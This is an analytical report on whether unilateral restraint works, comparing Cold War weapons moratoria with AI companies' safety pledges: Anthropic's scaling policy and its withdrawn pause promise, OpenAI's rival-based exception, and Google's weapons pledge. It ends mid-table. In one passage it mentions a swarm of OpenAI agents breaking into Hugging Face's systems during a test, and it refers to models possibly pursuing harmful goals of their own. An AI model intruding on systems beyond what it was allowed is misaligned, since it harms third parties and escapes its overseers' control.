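In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He offered to extend the halt if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, and carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months that the Soviet halt lasted. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet government had counted 24 by December 1986, including four that the Americans had not announced.

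At first the halt probably required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. Its programme of new nuclear weapons had slowed, while the American one, which began in 1981, was running at full pace. Some American officials also believed the Soviets had hurried through an unusual number of tests beforehand. Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests", so a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. But each extension added to the sacrifice, as with the installment costs in Quek's scheme. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, an American government analysis, FBIS (1986), noted that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public and might be under pressure to resume testing.

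Outsiders could check this refusal to test more easily than Nixon's, because distant instruments can detect the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion, although small explosions are harder to identify. In 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists could then monitor for secret tests from close by, without any agreement between the two governments.

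The Reagan administration gave several reasons for not joining in:

- It did not trust such promises. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985) recalls that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium, in 1961, with some 40 explosions in several weeks.
- It thought the announcement was propaganda. Gorbachev had told Reagan privately only a day before he told the world, which the American diplomat Jack Matlock described as typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected".
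- It feared that a halt would hold back American weapons, including Reagan's planned missile defences. A Soviet briefing paper from 1986 suggests that Moscow did hope for something like this.
- It believed that a country which relied on nuclear weapons had to test them.

The United States would probably have kept testing even if it had fully believed Gorbachev. On 5 December 1985, he offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt, which, according to Time, made the administration start to listen. On 23 December, Reagan signed a directive rejecting the halt anyway, on the ground that the United States would have to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons. Better inspection could have answered the complaint about trust, but it would not have changed that dependence.

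In March 1986 Gorbachev made the halt conditional, saying that the Soviet Union would not test until the United States next did, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet Union declared itself free of its commitment, but it did not test. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, and later to the end of the year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* counted 15 American tests up to that summer.

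Continuing the moratorium while the Americans tested made sense if Gorbachev wanted to build trust, since Osgood's GRIT strategy also tells the first mover to persist for a while without an answer. It failed as a threat because the Americans could see that testing brought no penalty. The internal Soviet *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, December 1986) set a firmer condition, that the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test came in February, and the Soviet halt ended.

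Bidgood and Revill think the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests helped revive talks on testing. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and full negotiations followed. In 1988 the two countries carried out a joint experiment in verifying tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited nuclear explosions. Alan Collins argues that Soviet persistence began to break down Western distrust. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman make the smaller claim that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few officials.

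However, these talks arguably followed the American agenda. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and he wanted better verification of the same two treaties. None of the results stopped a test. Relations were also improving for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the moratorium added. Reagan's attitude to Gorbachev was less dismissive than his officials' public statements. Some advisers wanted to call Gorbachev's broader disarmament plan of January 1986 a publicity stunt, but Reagan's diary shows that his first reaction had been positive, according to the National Security Archive. But that plan proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, which already interested Reagan.

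### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

The third refusal followed a failed coup in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev for three days. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds, as Sokov and Potter describe in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but said he would go ahead regardless.

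Again the first mover gave up little. The navy already wanted to remove nuclear missiles from its surface ships, allies in Europe were pressing for withdrawals, and the Gulf War had shown how well precise conventional weapons worked. Bush also wanted to save money. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was less keen, because he and his staff thought some of the weapons reassured allies. The pledge about ships also implied that the weapons could return in a crisis, because it covered only "normal circumstances", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

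Gorbachev answered eight days later with a promise to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. He went further on long-range weapons, taking 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and retiring three more submarines with a total of 48 missile launchers. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Yeltsin took over these promises and added to them.

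The number of weapons the two sides actually gave up is much harder to establish. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the fastest fall in its history, though this total covers more than Bush's initiative. Yeltsin promised that Russia would eliminate a third of its tactical weapons at sea, half of its nuclear anti-aircraft warheads and half of its airborne tactical weapons, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2022). Anyone who didn't know how many weapons Russia had to begin with couldn't work out how many it should have left.

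Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges had no legal force and no means of verification. The Atlantic Council says serious questions about Russian compliance arose almost from the start. The United States published the size of its stockpile in 2010, but Russia has been far less open. Russia may well have kept most of its promises, but nobody outside Russia could confirm it, so the initiatives could do little to maintain trust once relations worsened.

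### Why did only one of them get a matching answer?

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1985 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first mover gave up | All biological weapons, and later toxins | All nuclear tests | Ground-launched weapons, and routine deployment at sea |
| Cost to the first mover | Low | Low at first, then rising | Low, with some savings |
| Could the rival check? | Partly, through visits and press reports | Largely, with seismometers | No agreed way to check |
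| Rival's answer | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Kept testing | Made similar cuts within eight days |
| How long it lasted | The United States is still bound by the 1972 treaty | 19 months | Russian compliance uncertain |

Surprisingly, the Soviet Union matched Bush's pledges, which were the hardest to check. It had more evidence about Nixon's renunciation, and the United States could detect most Soviet tests, yet the rival did not follow in either case. Inspection may still affect how long restraint lasts, but in these cases it did not determine whether the rival joined in.

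The rival's own plans are a better explanation. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of developing new weapons and would have lost a great deal by stopping. Similarly, Soviet leaders in 1969 had an old biological weapons programme and were hearing about a new technology that might transform it. By 1991, however, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished their latest round of weapons development, and the Soviet Union was running out of money. One official in Moscow estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives have a better chance once weapons development has levelled off.

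They also recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, as signalling theory would suggest, but their cases support this only weakly. All three refusals required fairly little sacrifice when the leaders announced them, and the one whose sacrifice grew most, the test moratorium, got no matching halt. Nixon's was hard to reverse, since the Americans destroyed their stocks, but it didn't prevent the secret Soviet expansion. The two later cases fit the advice better, because a country can resume testing more easily than it can rebuild dismantled weapons.

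The way the leaders announced their decisions may also have mattered. On the day of his speech, Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Koch reports that Gorbachev was somewhat cautious but positive, and approved Bush's plan to say publicly that he expected a good response. In 1985 Reagan got only a letter. But Bush and Gorbachev also knew each other well, and two months earlier they had signed START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The reassurance model relies on this kind of earlier cooperation. Bidgood and Revill say they can't separate the effects of the personal approach from those of the good relationship or the size of the cuts.

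In his October 1991 speech, Gorbachev also announced a new one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests. He had made almost the same gesture in 1985, so comparing the two gives a rough way to separate the effect of the gesture from that of the politics around it. This time, it led members of both American parties to propose a halt of their own. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, and according to Bidgood and Revill the United States has not tested since. The end of the Cold War must explain much of the difference, but the gesture probably still contributed, since the physicist Frank von Hippel credits it with prompting the American bill.

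The same is probably true of the tactical weapons. Without Bush's speech, the Soviet cuts would probably have come later and in a different form. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* describes the Soviet Union as "unraveling anyway", and it would have had to cut its forces at some point. But its reply came within days and largely followed Bush's list. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that many senior officials doubted the American offer and needed persuading. For biological weapons, other causes are harder to rule out. Britain had proposed a separate treaty before Nixon acted, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China gave it a reason to seek better relations with the United States.

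Three cases can't establish how often rivals follow. Even if they were a random sample, one match in three cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because historians remember them for being dramatic or for what came afterwards. Less famous refusals have had mixed results. In 2019 Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich writes that this moratorium eventually failed, mostly because others did not reciprocate, although he thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe for a time. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The United Nations General Assembly took up the idea in a resolution that year, but in 2025 Italy was still only proposing that countries consider making it legally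 binding.

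## Have AI companies kept their public refusals?

AI companies have made public refusals for less than ten years, so their record is shorter than that of states. It is clearer in one respect, because several companies publish their safety policies and log each change. The best documented refusal is Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, which lasted from September 2023 to February 2026.

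### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework (a published policy that ties a company's safeguards to what its most capable models can do). The policy described levels of capability, such as being able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

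Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The refusal already depended on what rivals did, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

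Anthropic mostly kept the smaller promises in the policy, but it reported a few lapses from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and in one domain did not design the tests to give the safety margin it had promised. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Its disclosure of the lapses suggests that it was keeping track of its compliance. But a rival learns little from a three-day delay about whether the company would accept a long pause.

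The larger safeguards did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people make dangerous weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to such misuse without something like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public standard gave them a reason to cooperate.

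In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard. The standard already exempted the company from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that very few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just when it had to comply.

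### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and working on a list of security and monitoring projects. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At the higher thresholds, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to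 stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously presented some of the measures it now recommends to the industry as its own commitments.

Appendix A of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

1. If Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
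2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first promise applies when holding back hurts the company least, because it loses time but keeps its place in the race. The second is a conditional refusal, which can work even in the prisoner's dilemma but gives each developer a weaker incentive when there are more than two. If Anthropic has four rivals and one of them provides strong evidence that it is careful, this affects Anthropic's obligation only if the other three do the same. If each of those three independently has an 80% chance of doing so,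 the chance that all three will is only 51%.

Appendix A leaves out the case that worried people most in 2023, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The old policy didn't fully cover it either, because of the exception. Williams and Freund explain that the larger change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what rivals are doing. The table assumes that Anthropic has no clear lead and its safeguards are not ready.

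| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them are careful | Must delay | Must delay until it matches them |
| It can't tell | Must delay | May go ahead |
| At least one is careless | May go ahead | May go ahead |

Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. If it can't tell half the time, and each of the other two cases occurs a quarter of the time, the old policy required a delay in 75% of cases and the new one in 25%.

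The policy still makes it harder in some ways to go ahead with a dangerous model. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must then explicitly approve the report, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve themselves.

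### Five versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, without restoring the promise. In April, version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Rivals can't rely much on the added sentence, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have kept its word.

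Later changes in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced the group guaranteed to see an unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. But employees who know what the company is doing are well placed to notice a broken promise, so this change makes one slightly easier to hide. The three promises in Appendix A stayed the same.

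Both of the promises that can require a delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which kept changing. The old policy had a lower threshold, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold two weeks later.

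Anthropic's replacement threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress compared with what it would be without AI's help, and added an alternative test of whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In July, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by deciding that it would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company reasoned that a steady trend might well continue, whereas it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

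UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. According to the filing, none of the company's current models had crossed the self-improvement threshold, but future ones soon might, and the company was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over development. So the promises to delay in Appendix A had probably not yet been tested.

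Critics can read these changes as Anthropic rewriting a requirement whenever it comes close to applying. A more innocent explanation is that people discover a definition's flaws when they have to use it. Some of the changes also tightened the policy while others loosened it, and the next one might tighten it. Rivals have no good way to tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic writes the test, applies it and can revise it.

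### Why Anthropic gave the promise up

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

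Karnofsky's defence is more specific. The next levels of the old policy seemed to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach those levels within about two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or cutting back the business so far that it amounted to a pause. He didn't think it would be a good idea for Anthropic to do this alone. He thinks public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He had hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give governments a basis for regulation.

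He also thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring it could trigger a very expensive obligation. Suppose a pause would cost the company 100 and being caught hiding the crossing would cost it 300. The company loses less on average by hiding the crossing if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the pause would cost 600, it loses less by hiding the crossing even if it is sure to be caught. A stricter promise therefore needs either better outside checks or a larger penalty, and Anthropic's policy had neither.

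Critics replied that other people had relied on the promise. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it, and had urged him to hold the company to account. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the obligation to pause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making such promises, or of people making important plans because of them.

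The critics also object that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This seems too strong, since the ASL-3 work suggests that even a revocable promise can change what a company does. The objection is more convincing against the claim that the policy would produce a pause. A target that employees would be embarrassed to miss may be enough to get classifiers built, but stopping the business for a year or more requires something stronger.

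Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks. They think the third was best because being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow in practice.

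They are not fully reassured. Without the promise, they think Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have moved others to act, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem. They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep alone, such as a minimum level of spending on the goals in its roadmap.

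By Anthropic's own account, it has kept some of its new, easier promises. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to find at least as much as the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic itself judged whether it did. Under the updating model described earlier, keeping promises this easy is only weak evidence that a company would keep a painful one.

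### What did breaking the promise cost?

Anthropic may not have technically broken the promise, because it changed the policy before it had to pause and used a procedure that the policy allowed. But any rival that had expected Anthropic to stop in a future emergency no longer had reason to, so the effect on that rival was much the same as if Anthropic had broken the promise.

A promise ties a developer's hands, in Fearon's sense, only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise fits the test-or-skip games, in which a developer whose rival skips testing gets 2 if it tests and 3 if it skips too. So a penalty greater than 1 would have been enough to hold Anthropic to its promise, but it is hard to find anybody who could have imposed one.

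| Who might punish the company | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The board and the Trust | Refuse or oppose the change | The board approves changes after consulting the Trust |
| Staff and job applicants | Resign, protest or go elsewhere | Some people complained publicly about the broken promise |
| Investors | Pay less for the shares | The company reached a $2 trillion valuation nine months later |
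| Rivals | Give less weight to its next refusal | No clear evidence either way |

The valuation comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which also reports that it later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth if it had kept the promise, and investors may have preferred that it didn't. But any penalty they imposed did not prevent a very successful listing.

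Williams and Freund think a careless release under the old policy would have brought heavy public scrutiny and possibly government intervention. Anthropic avoided that risk by changing the policy first. Revising a promise brings a much smaller penalty than breaking it, because people are more likely to be angry about a dangerous product released in defiance of a promise than about an edited document. Anthropic also had a respectable explanation for the revision, which made the company harder to punish. Some laws now penalize companies for violating their published safety frameworks, but thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a document for California's law that is separate from its own policy.

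Rivals can learn less from the revision about Anthropic's motives than about the reliability of its promises. In the test-or-skip game, even a careful developer prefers to skip if its rival does. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is careful, and that a careful company in its position would drop the promise 70% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. After seeing the promise dropped, the rival would lower its estimate only to 44%. But it would also learn that Anthropic can release itself from a written commitment when keeping it becomes too burdensome, which applies to careful and careless companies alike. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If its competitors doubted it too, the revision could do little to reduce their trust.

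After giving up its promise to hold back, Anthropic twice did so in 2026 without having promised to. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, which were not among the risk categories in version 3.0. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed a training run. These decisions count in favour of its motives, but they are less useful to a rival planning its own schedule, which needs to know in advance when Anthropic will hold back and for how long.

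Opinions of the company are similarly mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin's complaints included version 3.0, $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei countered with examples including the Mythos delay, strict filters against biological misuse, a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepts that these decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

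Amodei also made a new promise in his November essay. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike Appendix A, this promise doesn't depend on competitors. But Amodei set no threshold for stopping and named nobody to judge whether the company has reached it. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would realise that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. The 2023 promise at least listed the capabilities that would trigger it, so critics could tell that the company had changed its mind.

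### OpenAI's exception and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI published its exception earlier, in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's careless release. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

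This is close to Anthropic's position between 2024 and 2026, in that both start with strong safeguards and allow the company to lower them if a rival is careless. The public acknowledgement is useful because competitors would learn from it that the condition had been met. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a long way without breaking its word, because the last condition only requires them to be more protective than the careless developer's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 100 on some scale and the other developer's scored 10, OpenAI could go down to 11. The requirement not to add to the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would judge that itself, and a company that wants to release a product can usually argue that one additional dangerous system makes little difference.

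Google's refusal was simpler and lasted longer. In 2017 the company began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. When the work became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract. That June it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, though it said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

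Google's exit may have delayed the Pentagon's project but did not end it. Palantir, an American data analysis company, took over much of the work and later won large contracts for the Maven system.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Both companies justified ending a refusal by pointing to less scrupulous competitors, who in Google's case were mainly foreign governments.

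Google's pledge came closer than Anthropic's to tying hands, because its audience in 2018 could clearly hurt the company. Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers, and many of its own staff objected to weapons work. By 2025 that audience was weaker. Google had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, and when it dropped the pledge, complaints from staff and human rights groups did not change its decision. The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, much longer than most AI product cycles, so a rival that relied on it in 2018 would have been right for quite some time, but only while Google's employees had the power and will to enforce it.

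### Scoring the companies' promises

These three cases are well known partly because companies changed their minds, so they may give too bleak a picture. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. These included promises to test models before release and to protect them from theft, and sixteen companies eventually signed. The paper scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

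The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so the low average was mostly due to companies that had disclosed nothing relevant.

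A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. It may protect its models well but say nothing, since describing its defences could help an attacker. Another company can publish an impressive policy and then ignore it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can check than of how companies behave. What outsiders can check also matters to a rival deciding whether to trust a refusal, because it can't reward restraint that it can't see. Unlike most refusals in this report, these commitments were made at a government's request and alongside competitors, and many were vague enough that companies could keep them without giving up much.

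In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was failing to specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development.

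The second study assessed what companies had promised, not whether they kept their promises, and it came out before Anthropic's rewrite. Its low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop one. But the study helps explain why there are so few clear cases of a broken refusal in AI, since most companies had never specified the point at which they would stop.

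## Have rival AI companies followed a first mover?

A rival has followed a first mover if it changed its conduct because of the first mover's refusal and then kept to the change. An approving post by the rival's chief executive doesn't count, and a matching promise counts only once the rival acts on it.

It is hard to tell whether one AI company's safeguard caused others to adopt it, because they all react to the same accidents, laws, customers and job applicants. Several may adopt a safeguard within weeks of each other without copying anyone. Suppose a serious incident would by itself lead 70% of companies to adopt a certain safeguard, and a competitor's refusal to proceed without it raises that to 85%. Even if every company that adopts the safeguard does so after the refusal, only 15 in every 85, or about 18%, do so because of it. Imitation is easier to recognise when a rival copies a distinctive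 detail or acts before any government has asked it to.

### A delay that nobody had heard about

Anthropic first showed this kind of restraint when it delayed the release of Claude. In a March 2023 statement, the company said it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, and began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022.

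In its brief, CSET credits Anthropic with waiting until a competitor had a similar product on the market, and counts the revenue the company lost as an installment cost. In CSET's view, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the rushing and corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke elsewhere.

No rival held back, and Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots in February 2023. But the episode is weak evidence about public refusals, because Anthropic explained its refusal to release Claude only as it was ending it, and OpenAI could hardly have followed it before then. It is better evidence of how little time one company can gain alone, since ChatGPT appeared within about six to nine months of Claude's training. An announcement in 2022 might have had more effect, but OpenAI might also have learned from it that a good chatbot was now possible and that Anthropic was in no hurry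 to sell its own.

### Who copied the safety frameworks?

Anthropic meant its Responsible Scaling Policy to be both an internal guidebook and a model for safety standards across the industry, according to an Anthropic page that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Many companies later published something similar, but governments were pressing them to do so for much of that time.

| Date | Who published a framework | Government pressure at the time |
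|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The White House had obtained general safety promises in July |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before its November summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A summit in Seoul was days away |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
| From January 2026 | Large developers covered by California's law | The law requires a published framework |

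OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of a rival copying Anthropic. It appeared three months after Anthropic's and had the same unusual structure, which set capability levels for each type of danger and attached safeguards to those levels. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that OpenAI would copy Anthropic, and a copied policy would have this structure 90% of the time and an independent one 20% of the time, then the shared structure raises the chance of copying to 82%.

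However, the two companies could have got the idea from the same source. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was promoting this design to developers in September 2023. If there was a 60% chance that METR's advice would have led OpenAI to the same structure without copying, the chance that OpenAI copied rises only to 60%.

For the companies that published in February 2025, the deadline is enough to explain the timing but not the content. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to say how they would stay below them, which closely resembles what Anthropic had written eight months earlier. If the officials who drafted the agreement borrowed from Anthropic, then Anthropic did influence Meta and Amazon, but it needed governments to do so. This makes unilateral action look less effective than direct imitation would, but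 it is probably a more important result, because a summit can reach companies that don't care what Anthropic does.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. But Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often don't specify the capabilities at which a company would pause, and Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause. Rivals copied the practice of publishing thresholds, tests and safeguards, and mostly kept to it. The most expensive part of Anthropic's policy, the refusal to go ahead without adequate safeguards, spread much less.

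### A promise matched within hours

The clearest case of a rival answering a first mover directly is OpenAI's response to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. After Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

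Altman responded to a specific proposal by name on the day it appeared, so Amodei almost certainly prompted the promise. But OpenAI had other reasons to make one. In July, a swarm of its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei also linked his essay to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, so he was not the only person asking for a slower pace. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Any access these companies have granted since is therefore hard to attribute to Amodei alone.

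Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms, which can be compared with the promise in Amodei's essay.

| What Amodei promised | What METR received |
|---|---|
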